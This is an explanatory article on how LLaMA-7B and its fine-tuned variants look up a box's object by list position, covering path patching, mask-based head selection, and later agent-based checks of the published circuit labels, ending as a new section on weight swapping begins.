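# How Llama-family language models look up an entity's attribute by its order in the text, and what fine-tuning does to that circuit

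## What does a model have to do to answer "Box F contains the"?

Entity tracking is the ability to infer from earlier text what is true of something the text has named. Readers need it to know what is in the bowl partway through a recipe, or who has a key that passes from one character to another in a story. Large language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time, can do this to some degree. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out how.

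In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the computation in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They then looked for the same computation in three fine-tuned versions, which developers had trained further on other material. The comparison was interesting because two of those versions had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet had become much better at entity tracking.

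### The box task

The test comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each prompt describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. It breaks off after naming one box, and the model has to list that box's contents.

The task is deliberately artificial because models could pass more natural tests without tracking anything. Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment on beakers of coloured liquid and found that 87.6% of its test cases were trivial because the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty. The experiment's classifier, which predicted the beakers' states from a model's internal representations, scored 86.8% on the trivial cases and 3.1% on the rest. Boxes holding random household objects give a model fewer ways to succeed without tracking, since ordinary text doesn't suggest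 that a bell belongs in Box 1.

Prakash and colleagues simplified the task. Each of the seven boxes is labeled with a random letter and holds one object, which never moves. Every object's name is a single token (the unit of text a model processes, a word or part of a word). A prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", continues in the same way for all seven boxes, and ends "Box F contains the". The correct next token is "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct about 14% of the time.

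Removing the operations changes what the task tests. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which uses the original task, treats a box that no operation has touched as a trivial case, because copying from the opening description is enough. Every question in the reduced version is of that kind. The reduced version measures binding (the model's internal record of which object goes with which box) and the lookup that uses this record, but not how well the model keeps track of a changing scene.

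That narrows the task, though LLaMA-7B still gets about a third of the questions wrong. The lookup may also matter in the harder setting. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models facing several operations retrieve the relevant pieces and combine them at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state of the world as they go.

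The word order also changed. Kim and Schuster wrote "Box 0 contains the painting, Box 1 contains the bell". A question ending "Box 1 contains the" would repeat the start of a clause word for word, so a model could answer by finding the longest matching stretch of text and copying what came next. Language models have components suited to this, called "induction heads", which search the text for an earlier copy of the current token and then copy the token after it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found them in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Induction heads work even on random tokens, provided the sequence repeats.

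Prakash and colleagues therefore put the object before the box. In their list, a comma and the next clause follow "Box F", and "contains the" doesn't appear until the question. A model that only copied what came after "Box F" would wrongly answer "the computer".

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

LLaMA-7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector.

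The running sum at a given position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and predicts the token with the highest score. The information that identifies "apple" must therefore reach the stream at the final "the" by the end of the last layer, and only attention can move it there from another position.

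Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel within each layer. A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

and compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ itself and at all earlier positions. A function called softmax turns the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. (Real models also rescale these products and build in information about token positions.) The head then adds this to the stream at position $i$:

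$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and much of the research on the box task depends on distinguishing them.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each (model table in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026), for a total of 1,024 heads. A head can do different work at different tokens, so the candidates are pairs of a head and a token position. Bau, Rott Shaham and colleagues count 55,296 such pairs in their slides for the fine-tuning study, which corresponds to a prompt of 54 tokens.

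A head can use only what the stream already contains, so a lookup with several steps needs later heads to read what earlier heads wrote. Suppose an early head at the "F" in the question writes information about F's clause into the stream there. When a later head at the final "the" attends to that "F", the value vector at "F" includes this information, so the head moves it to the final token. Using one head's output as part of another's value is called V-composition.

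Once the information is at the final token, a still later head at that position can compute its query from it, so the information determines where that head attends. This is called Q-composition. In K-composition, an early head changes the keys, which affects which tokens a later head attends to. Induction heads rely on K-composition: one head writes the identity of the previous token into each token's residual stream, and a later head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

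### Testing a head by replacing its output

Attention weights show where a head reads, but not whether the answer depends on it. To test that, researchers intervene on the model while it runs, usually with activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks this method down into three runs.

With two boxes, the clean prompt is "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the", and its answer is "apple". The corrupted prompt is the same except that it ends with "Box Q contains the", so its answer is "computer".

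1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored output from the clean run.

If the third run shifts the prediction from "computer" towards "apple", that head carries something the answer depends on. To measure the shift, let $D$ be the logit of "apple" minus the logit of "computer". The patching effect is then

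$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the plain probability of the right token, partly because probability can miss heads that push against the right answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters more than one might expect. Some earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones, as in the box example, and the two methods often pointed to different components. In one test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI, noise produced peak effects two to five times as large as swaps did. Their explanation, which they call tentative, is that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it normally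 processes and so disrupts the mechanism under study. Swapped tokens leave an ordinary prompt with a different answer. (Path patching, the variant that Prakash and colleagues used to find their circuit, restricts the replacement to the route between two chosen components.)

Mean ablation, a less precise method, replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts. If a head's output identifies "apple" in the two-box prompt, averaging over prompts with other objects, letters and questions removes that information, along with anything else specific to the prompt, and keeps what the head always contributes.

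Prakash and colleagues used mean ablation to test whole groups of heads. They ablated every head outside a proposed circuit and measured the model's accuracy on 500 prompts. Good accuracy means that the circuit's heads are enough to do the task, given that the MLPs stay in place.

### Three ways to find the apple

If the two-box patch brings back "apple", the patched head's output might have contained the word "apple", the letter F, or a signal meaning "the first clause". The result would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from this patch which of these three possible strategies the model uses.

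While processing the list, the model could use some attention heads to copy "apple" into the residual stream at the "F" that follows it. When "F" appears again in the question, other heads would retrieve the word from the earlier "F" and pass it to the final token.

The model could instead match the box label. It would copy the letter F to the final token, where a late head would use it as a query to search the list for the same letter. This is awkward because the list names each object before its box. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the residual stream at "apple" cannot contain the letter that comes after it. The search would have to end at the "F" in the list, and the model would need another mechanism to get from there to "apple".

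The remaining possibility is to use position in the list. Earlier heads would determine that the queried box belongs to the first clause and pass on only that position, as an order index. A late head would then find the object in the first clause and copy it. This requires an extra step at the start to convert the box's letter into a position, but it avoids the difficulty with word order because the number of clauses before "apple" is already fixed when the model reaches that word.

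On normal prompts all three strategies give the same answers, so accuracy cannot tell them apart. Patching between suitably mismatched prompts can. Take as the receiving prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, the hat is in Box M. Box F contains the". Take the replacement output from a run on "The map is in Box F, the bell is in Box M, the cup is in Box Q. Box Q contains the", where the right answer is "cup". The prediction after patching then depends on what the patched head carries:

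| What the head's output carries | Its content in the second prompt | Expected answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The object | cup | cup |
| The box label | Q | computer |
| The order index | third | hat |
| None of these | – | apple (unchanged) |

An answer of "cup" would be striking because the receiving prompt doesn't mention a cup. Prakash and colleagues built their prompt pairs on this principle, with a separate set for each hypothesis.

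A single model can use more than one of these strategies. Whatever happens earlier, the object's identity has to reach the final token for the model to produce the word. The hypotheses are best read as claims about particular links in a chain of attention heads, and different links may carry different information.

### The four models

LLaMA-7B is the smallest of the models that *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues) introduced in February 2023. The models range from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Meta trained them entirely on publicly available data and released them to researchers. The other three models in the comparison start from LLaMA-7B's weights.

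Vicuna-7B is a chat model. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot exchanges.

Liu and Low (2023) introduced Goat-7B in *Goat*. They used a Python script to generate about a million arithmetic questions and answers, and phrased the questions in various ways, such as "Calculate 24 x 79" or "What is 2546/38?". The model learned to give the result directly for addition and subtraction, and to write out intermediate steps first for long multiplication and division.

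Liu and Low trained Goat-7B from LLaMA-7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to selected matrices in the form of a product of two much thinner matrices. They applied LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. The MLP weights are the same in both models, so any difference between them originates in the attention heads.

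Prakash and colleagues made FLoat-7B themselves by fine-tuning all of LLaMA-7B's weights on Goat's data, without LoRA, to check whether their findings depended on the restricted form of Goat's updates. Goat and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet both answer 82% of the box questions correctly, compared with 66% for LLaMA-7B and 67% for Vicuna-7B.

All four models date from 2023 and are much smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They suit this kind of research because their weights are open. Patching and ablation involve stopping a model partway through its computation and overwriting the output of a single head, which can't be done through a chat window.

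## Which attention heads carry the answer, and how were they found?

Overwriting a head's output shows whether the answer depends on that head, but not how its information reaches the answer. If a head in layer 8 matters, its output might feed into a head in layer 10 or layer 20, or it might raise the score of "apple" directly. Mapping a circuit means testing these routes separately.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching for this purpose in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They used it to explain how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They traced the answer "Mary" back through 26 attention heads. Prakash and colleagues applied the same method, and most of the same checks, to the box task.

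### Patching one connection

Path patching tests the connection between a sender and a receiver. The sender is a head at a particular token. The receiver is either an input to later heads (their queries, keys or values) or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The method uses an original prompt and a second prompt with different content:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every head's output.
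2. Run it on the second prompt and store every head's output again.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Hold every head at its stored original output except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. Record what the receiver would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the recorded value in the receiver's place, and let everything after it compute normally.

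Step 3 distinguishes path patching from ordinary activation patching. Because the other heads stay fixed, the change cannot travel from sender to receiver through a third head. It can still pass through the MLPs, which respond to it as usual, so a "direct" connection between two heads may include some MLP processing. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the method into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises.

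Prakash and colleagues used 300 box prompts as originals. They paired each one with a noise prompt in which the objects, the box labels and the question were random. Let $p_{\text{org}}$ be the probability that the model gives the right object on the original prompt, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability after patching one connection. The score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

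If patching lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, the score is −0.25. The most important connections have the most negative scores, because this search puts noise into a working run and measures how much the probability falls. The earlier two-box example did the reverse, putting clean output into a corrupted run to see whether the answer recovered.

The noise prompt changes the object, the label and the question together, so the score doesn't show what information passes along a connection. *The Same But Different* (2024) uses path patching to compare models trained on different languages and notes the same limit, that the method alone only identifies important heads.

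### Working back from the output

Prakash and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits at the final token. The heads with the most negative scores, called group A, attend mainly to the correct object in the list.

They then repeated the search with the heads they had just found as receivers. Group B consists of heads that affect the queries of group A, group C of heads that affect the values of group B, and group D of heads that affect the values of group C. Information passes through the groups in the opposite order, from D to A:

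| Group | Token where it acts | Attends mainly to | What it feeds | Layers (of 0–31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure reader | Queried box's label in the list | Its own clause | Values of group C | 8–12 |
| C, position detector | Box label in the question | Same label in the list | Values of group B | 1–13 |
| B, position transmitter | Final token | Box label in the question | Queries of group A | 11–19 |
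| A, value fetcher | Final token | Correct object in the list | The logits | 14–29 |

The names for groups A, B and C come from later experiments on what those heads carry. Group D is named only for where its heads attend.

The prompt that begins "The apple is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the" shows how the groups fit together. In the example below, L21H3 means head 3 in layer 21, with both numbered from zero. Prakash and colleagues use this head to illustrate group A. The example heads for the other three groups are the first in each group's published list.

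L8H21 (group D) attends from the "F" in the list to the tokens of the clause containing it, "The apple is in Box F", and writes information about the clause into the residual stream at that "F". L10H3 (group C) attends from the "F" in the question to the "F" in the list. The value vector at the "F" in the list includes what group D wrote, so L10H3 copies some of that information to the question.

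L14H27 (group B) attends from the final "the" to the "F" in the question and moves the information from "F" to "the", again through its values. L21H3 (group A) also acts at the final "the", but in a later layer, so it can compute its query from the residual stream that group B has changed. With this query, it attends to "apple" in the first clause and copies information from that token, which raises the logit of "apple".

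The first two links are V-composition and the last is Q-composition. Together, groups D, C and B determine which token group A attends to. Group A takes the object from the token "apple", not from either "F", which counts against the idea that the model stores the object at the box label and retrieves it from there. This doesn't show whether the signal from B to A contains the box label, a position in the list, or something else that identifies "apple".

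### Blocking attention between tokens

A separate experiment supports this route. Prakash and colleagues adapted attention knockout, which blocks the heads at one token from attending to another token. Earlier researchers had used it to study how models recall facts. Prakash and colleagues first blocked attention between a pair of tokens in every layer, then unblocked one layer after another to see when accuracy recovered.

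At the final token, heads in the earlier layers relied on access to the box label in the question, and heads in the later layers relied on access to the correct object. Blocking access to a randomly chosen earlier token had no harmful effect. At the box label in the question, heads in the early layers relied on access to the same label in the list. Path patching had identified the same pairs of tokens. The knockout affects all 32 heads in a layer together, so it supports the route between tokens but doesn't confirm that any particular head belongs to the circuit.

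Knockout also has a technical problem. Attention weights add up to one, so blocking a token before the softmax shifts its weight to the other tokens. Accuracy might then fall because the head brings in more wrong information, and not only because it lacks the right information. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* by setting the blocked weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The random-token control in the LLaMA-7B experiment only partly deals with the problem, because late heads attend strongly to the correct object, and blocking it shifts much more weight than blocking a token they mostly ignore.

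He and colleagues applied their version to Qwen3-8B, a more recent 36-layer model from Alibaba. The model had to repeat a name, such as "Einstein", from the prompt. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model did almost all of the copying. In LLaMA-7B, 34 of the 40 heads that remain in group A after pruning are also in the second half.

The late layers of Qwen3-8B also depended on earlier processing. In two of the five prompt formats, stopping the surrounding tokens from attending to the name made the late layers attend to it much less, and the model often gave a wrong answer. Restoring the final token's attention to the name made the model name the right person again in almost every case. This resembles the link from group B to group A, since information from earlier in the computation determines where the late heads attend. The comparison is limited because each of these prompts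 contains only one person's name, so the model doesn't have to choose among seven boxes.

### From 90 nodes to 72

Path patching ranks heads but gives no clear cutoff for how many to include. Prakash and colleagues set the group sizes by hand, with 50 heads in group A, 10 in B, 25 in C and 5 in D. They don't report how the results would change with other sizes.

They then pruned this initial circuit of 90 with a minimality criterion, which asks whether each head contributes enough to keep. Removing heads one at a time would be misleading if several do the same job, because the others could make up for whichever one is missing. The test therefore removes some of the other heads first. Let $v$ be the head under test and $K$ a set of other heads from the same group. Let $a$ be the circuit's accuracy on 500 prompts without $K$, and $b$ its accuracy without both $K$ and $v$. The contribution of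 $v$ is

$$\frac{a - b}{b}$$

If $a$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.59, the contribution is 0.01/0.59, or about 1.7%. Heads that scored below 1% dropped out.

Wang and colleagues usually took $K$ to be the whole group. That doesn't work for a group as large as A, because removing it damages the circuit so badly that no single head can make a noticeable difference. Prakash and colleagues instead ranked the other heads in the group by how much removing each one along with $v$ damaged the circuit, and took up to the top 30% as $K$.

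This choice of $K$ favours keeping heads, because each head is tested with its closest substitutes removed. The 1% threshold is also low, since at an accuracy of 0.6 it amounts to about three prompts out of 500. The pruned circuit may therefore not be the smallest one that works, and some of its weaker heads might not pass the test on different prompts.

Pruning left 72 nodes: 40 in group A, 7 in B, 20 in C and all 5 in D. Each node is a head at a particular token position, so the same head can appear in more than one group. In the published lists, L11H23 is in B, C and D, L12H23 is in B and D, and L13H0 and L13H14 are in B and C. Counting each head once leaves 67, or 6.5% of the model's 1,024 heads.

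The circuit includes 72 of the 55,296 pairs, or 0.13%. The 6.5% figure gives a better idea of how much of the model's attention the task uses, because most of the 55,296 pairs involve tokens in the other six clauses. Four of the seven group B heads also belong to another group, so the groups are better understood as roles at particular tokens than as separate sets of heads.

### How well the circuit works alone

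Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model answered 66% of the prompts correctly, the same as the intact model, so the circuit's faithfulness was 1.00. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position had an average faithfulness of 0.00.

The random circuits show that the choice of heads matters, but they are a weak baseline. Their average of 0.00 is well below chance, so a model reduced to a random circuit probably doesn't name any of the seven objects most of the time. Another plausible circuit would be a more demanding comparison. Wang and colleagues made one for GPT-2 small by leaving several kinds of heads out of their full circuit. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, and only further tests showed that it was less complete.

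Heads outside the circuit may also contribute to a score of 1.00. Mean ablation keeps whatever a head always contributes, and every box prompt has the same format, so these heads may still help with the part of the task that is the same in every prompt.

Prakash and colleagues also kept every MLP layer as part of the computation, without testing any of them, because they were mainly interested in how attention moves information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP after the first layer and the model still performed well, but it couldn't do the task when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. If LLaMA-7B is similar, the description of the circuit covers the route the information takes but leaves out much of the processing along the way.

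Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also found that faithfulness scores can change a great deal with seemingly minor choices, such as what replaces a removed output, or whether researchers remove whole components or only the connections between them.

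The search tests connections, but the faithfulness test removes whole heads, the same mismatch they point out in Wang and colleagues' work. The remaining heads can then influence one another by any route, including routes the search never selected. The score of 1.00 is therefore better evidence for the list of heads than for the connections from D to C to B to A.

The circuit's exact match with the full model's accuracy may be partly a coincidence. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently make the right answer less likely. The LLaMA-7B circuit excludes any such heads, because the search kept only heads with the most negative scores and the pruning kept only heads that help. If the circuit also lacks some useful heads, the two omissions could cancel out and leave its accuracy the same as the full model's. The larger circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Goat-7B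 provides some evidence for this. It scores 0.77 when run in LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.66 for the full model, and they suspect that harmful heads in LLaMA-7B explain the difference.

### What happens when a group is missing

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that do the same job as the ones it includes. Suppose a model has two independent ways of finding the apple, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would match the full model's accuracy. Researchers would notice the omission only if they disabled that one in both the circuit and the full model, because the circuit would fail while the full model would still find the apple.

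Completeness tests for this. Researchers remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the accuracies that remain. The gap between the two should be small for every possible $K$. With 72 nodes there are far too many sets to try, so Prakash and colleagues tested ten random sets and each of the four groups:

| Nodes removed | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of full model | Gap |
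|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Random sets (average) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| A, value fetcher | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B, position transmitter | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| C, position detector | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D, structure reader | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

They conclude that the circuit is not perfectly complete. They did not run the hardest of Wang and colleagues' tests, which searches for the set of heads that produces the largest gap, so the gaps they measured may understate the problem. The GPT-2 small circuit passed the two easier tests but failed this one, with a gap as large as 87% of the model's original performance.

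Without group A, the circuit gets nothing right, as expected if none of its remaining heads can fetch the object. The full model without group A still gets 19% right, so heads outside the circuit must be able to supply objects. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed some heads that normally contribute, or that the model may have backup heads, which take over only when the usual ones are missing.

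Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out the three main heads that copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. LLaMA-7B recovers far less when the 40 heads in Group A are knocked out. Its accuracy of 0.19 is not much better than chance (0.14), so the rest of the model can apparently name an object from the list but seldom the right one. Group A is much larger than the set removed from GPT-2 small, though, and may already include some backup heads.

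Removing group B leaves the full model with slightly higher accuracy, 0.23, so a little of the information may reach the final token by another route. Group C seems the hardest to replace, since removing it lowers the full model's accuracy to 0.04, well below chance. Without group C, the full model and the circuit both fail almost completely, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the circuit includes every head that does this work.

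Group D matters much less. Without it, the full model still scores 0.58, down from 0.66, and even the circuit scores 0.46. Layer order helps explain this. The earliest group D heads are in layer 8, and eight of the 20 group C heads are in that layer or below, so those eight must read the residual stream before group D has changed it.

The full model loses 0.08 when group D is removed and the circuit loses 0.20, which suggests that heads outside the circuit do some of the same work and make up for part of the loss. Prakash and colleagues limited group D to five heads from the start, and pruning could only make it smaller.

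## Do the heads pass on the object, the box label or the order index?

Path patching traced a route from group D through C and B to group A, but didn't show what passes along it. To find out, Prakash and colleagues patched the same heads again with deliberately mismatched prompts. They used desiderata-based component masking (DCM) to choose which heads to patch.

### Training a mask over the heads

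Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced DCM to find the parts of LLaMA-13B that look up the value of a variable in short arithmetic problems. A desideratum, in their sense, specifies how the answer should change if one patches the right components. It consists of many examples, each with three parts:

- an original prompt, on which the model runs
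- an alternate prompt, which supplies the replacement outputs
- a target, which is the answer the model should give after the patch

The target can be the right answer to one of the prompts, or to neither.

Patching heads one at a time could miss heads that share a function, just as removing them one at a time could. Trying every combination is impractical, since the 20 heads in group C alone have over a million subsets.

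DCM avoids this by giving each head $h$ an adjustable weight $w_h$ between 0 and 1, and replacing the head's output with a blend:

$$w_h\,o_h + (1 - w_h)\,a_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output in the current run on the original prompt, and $a_h$ is its output on the alternate prompt. A weight of 1 keeps $o_h$, and a weight of 0 patches in $a_h$ instead. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together. After training, DCM rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and selects the heads at 0.

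For the box task, Prakash and colleagues trained the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + 0.01 \sum_h (1 - w_h)$$

The first term rewards patches that raise the target's logit. The second adds a penalty of 0.01 for each fully patched head, which removes heads that contribute nothing. This penalty is very small and totals only 0.4 when all 40 heads in group A are fully patched. A head can stay in the selection if patching it raises the target's logit by slightly more than 0.01 on average. A selected head therefore contributes something, but not necessarily much.

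For each group, they trained a separate mask for each of three tests, making two passes through 1,000 training examples. Then they patched the selected heads on 500 new examples per test and counted how often the model gave the target, repeating this ten times with different samples. The count is an important check because the loss depends only on the target's logit, which can rise without the target becoming the model's answer.

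The choice of tests can change which components DCM finds. Davies and colleagues wanted to find the components that copy the value of a variable $x$ to the final token, before the model does the arithmetic. They first used a single test, in which the alternate prompt gave $x$ a different value and patching should switch the model's answer to the alternate prompt's answer. Training selected ten MLPs, nearly all in late layers, and patching them switched the answer in 93% of new cases.

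However, these MLPs were probably the wrong components. If patching them copied $x$, changing the operation in the alternate prompt, such as from addition to subtraction, should not have changed the answer. With the ten MLPs patched, the answer stayed the same only 11% of the time. Davies and colleagues suggest that the MLPs write the finished result. After they added this requirement as a second test, DCM selected nine attention heads and one MLP, which together scored 84% and 82% on the two tests. These components also worked on multiplication problems, which the training examples hadn't included.

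Prakash and colleagues did not combine tests in this way, and each of their masks has a single target. But they limited the search to heads that path patching had placed in the group, so DCM couldn't pick a late MLP that only writes the answer. Comparing the three tests also gives some protection, since they have different targets.

### Three tests on one pair of lists

Their published example uses two lists of three boxes, with no objects or labels in common:

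| | First clause | Second clause | Third clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | document, Box X | pot, Box Y | cross, Box Z |
| Alternate list | book, Box A | cup, Box B | computer, Box C |

The original question always asks about Box X, so the answer without patching should be "document". Only the question after the alternate list changes:

| Test | Alternate question | If the heads carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the order index | Target |
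|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup | no matching box | pot | cup |
| Label | Box Y | no object to carry | pot | no index to carry | pot |
| Position | Box C | computer | no matching box | cross | cross |

In the object test, the model can answer "cup" only if the patched heads bring the word with them.

In the label test, the alternate prompt is a list of Boxes A, B and C followed by a question about Box Y. Box Y therefore has no object or position in that list. If patching changes the answer to "pot", the heads must have carried the letter Y, which the model then matched with Box Y in the original list.

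In the position test, the alternate question is about the third box in its list, which holds the computer, and the target is "cross", the third object in the original list. The shared position connects the two prompts. The heads can't have copied the word "cross" from the alternate prompt, because it doesn't appear there. The original list has no Box C, so the label can't lead to "cross" either.

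This rules out the object and the label, but "third" could still mean several things. For example, in lists with the same format, the third clause always starts the same number of tokens from the beginning, so the heads could be passing on that token position instead of the order index. Further tests had to separate these possibilities.

The label test also has a weakness, because group C heads normally attend from the label in the question to the same label in the list, and the alternate list has no Box Y. A head that passes on the label only after attending to a matching label would fail the test. Group B heads are less affected because they read from the label in the question, where Y does appear. They also supply the signal that group A uses to find its object, so their result matters more for choosing among the hypotheses.

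All three tests replace a head's output, so they don't directly show what determines where the head attends. A head in group A can use an order index to find the right clause and then output only the object.

### What the heads carry in LLaMA-7B

DCM selected all the heads in group A on the object test, and most of those in groups B and C on the position test:

| Group | Heads in group | Heads DCM selected | What they carry | Name |
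|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | Object | Value fetcher |
| B | 7 | 5 | Order index | Position transmitter |
| C | 20 | 14 | Order index | Position detector |
| D | 5 | – | Not identified | Structure reader |

Patching on new examples gave the same pattern. Patching group A mainly changed the answer to the alternate prompt's object, while patching groups B and C mainly changed it to the object at the alternate prompt's position. Group D was insensitive to all three tests.

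The signal therefore changes from head to head. In the apple example, L10H3 and L14H27 pass on a signal meaning "first", and only L21H3 brings in the word "apple". The model needs the letter F to match the question with the list, but the groups of heads that guide the final lookup mainly pass on a position in the list.

Prakash and colleagues ran five variants of the position test that changed the wording or punctuation of the alternate prompt but kept the clauses in order. Patching the five selected heads in group B produced the target 34% to 38% of the time. This is a substantial effect, because the target is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model answers only 66% of ordinary prompts correctly, so even a perfect transfer of the order index would probably fall well short of 100%, but patching these heads still fails to move the answer to the expected place in most cases.

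DCM also left out two heads in group B and six in group C. L13H0 and L13H14 belong to both groups, but DCM didn't select them in either. Path patching showed that they matter, but the position test doesn't explain why.

### The structure readers

None of the three tests identified what group D's five heads carry. The name "structure reader" describes only where they attend, and Prakash and colleagues call their function a "mystery".

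The position test does not support the idea that structure readers write the order index at each box label for group C to collect. If their output contained the order index, patching it should have moved the answer to another place in the list.

The group D heads also can't be group C's only source of the order index, because seven of the 14 selected heads in group C come too early to read anything that group D writes.

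Two of the five structure readers carry the order index when they act at other tokens. DCM selected L11H23 in both B and C, and L12H23 in B. It is still unknown what any of the five heads contributes at the box label in the list.

### Checking the value fetchers one by one

Four of the five researchers behind the fine-tuning study later helped re-examine its labels. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic language model, to test whether it could work out what the components do in six circuits from earlier studies. For LLaMA-7B, the agent examined 64 heads: all of groups A and D, and the heads that DCM had selected in B and C.

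The agent studied each head separately. It started with example prompts, proposed several hypotheses, and chose experiments to test them, including patching on prompts it wrote itself. Across all the circuits, it averaged about 14 tool calls per component. A simpler system interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass.

A second language model, GPT-5, compared the AI systems' descriptions with the published ones. Treating the published descriptions as correct was questionable, especially for group D. According to the reference description, structure readers collect information about the sentence structure, which is a stronger claim than the original tests support.

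Both systems identified several value fetchers that did not consistently behave as described. Haklay and colleagues then checked all 40 on 500 prompts, using three measures:

- how often the head attended most strongly to the correct object
- how often its output, converted directly into token scores, most favoured a wrong object from the list
- how often replacing its output with one from another prompt raised the probability of the right answer by at least 1%

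A good value fetcher should score high on the first measure and low on the other two. These four heads show how much the results varied:

| Head | Attends most to correct object | Output most favours a wrong object | Replacing it helps the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L15H5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| L21H3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| L24H5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| L14H13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads, all in layers 15 to 21, attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. None of the 11 heads from layer 23 onwards did so in more than 36% of prompts.

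A value fetcher can score below 100% because it will fetch the wrong object if group B sends it the wrong order index. LLaMA-7B gets about a third of these questions wrong, so wrong indexes could explain L21H3's score of 72%, but hardly L24H5's 17%. L24H5 does seem to fetch objects, though usually the wrong ones. L14H13 almost never attends most strongly to the correct object, and its output never favoured a wrong object most, so it may not fetch objects at all.

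The third measure seems more favorable to the original label. No head scored above 18%, so none regularly worked against the right answer. But a head with almost no effect would also score low, so this doesn't show that every head helps.

The design of the object test may explain why DCM nevertheless selected all 40 heads. The target, such as "cup", isn't in the original prompt. A head that copied objects from the alternate list indiscriminately would sometimes copy "cup", and patching that head would raise the target's logit slightly. Because the penalty is only 0.01 per head, a slight increase would be enough for DCM to select it. The object test is good evidence that group A as a whole supplies the object, but much weaker evidence that each head in it selects the right one.

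These disagreements are more informative than any agreement between the agent and the published account, because an agent could reach a plausible description partly by guessing. Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without letting it run experiments. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit, yet often outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. In the reply they print, though, it misses the main finding. It proposes that heads copy information about the object to the box label, and never mentions the order of the list.

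### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also tested the published groups by exchanging heads' weights, which doesn't require any description of what the heads do. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions.

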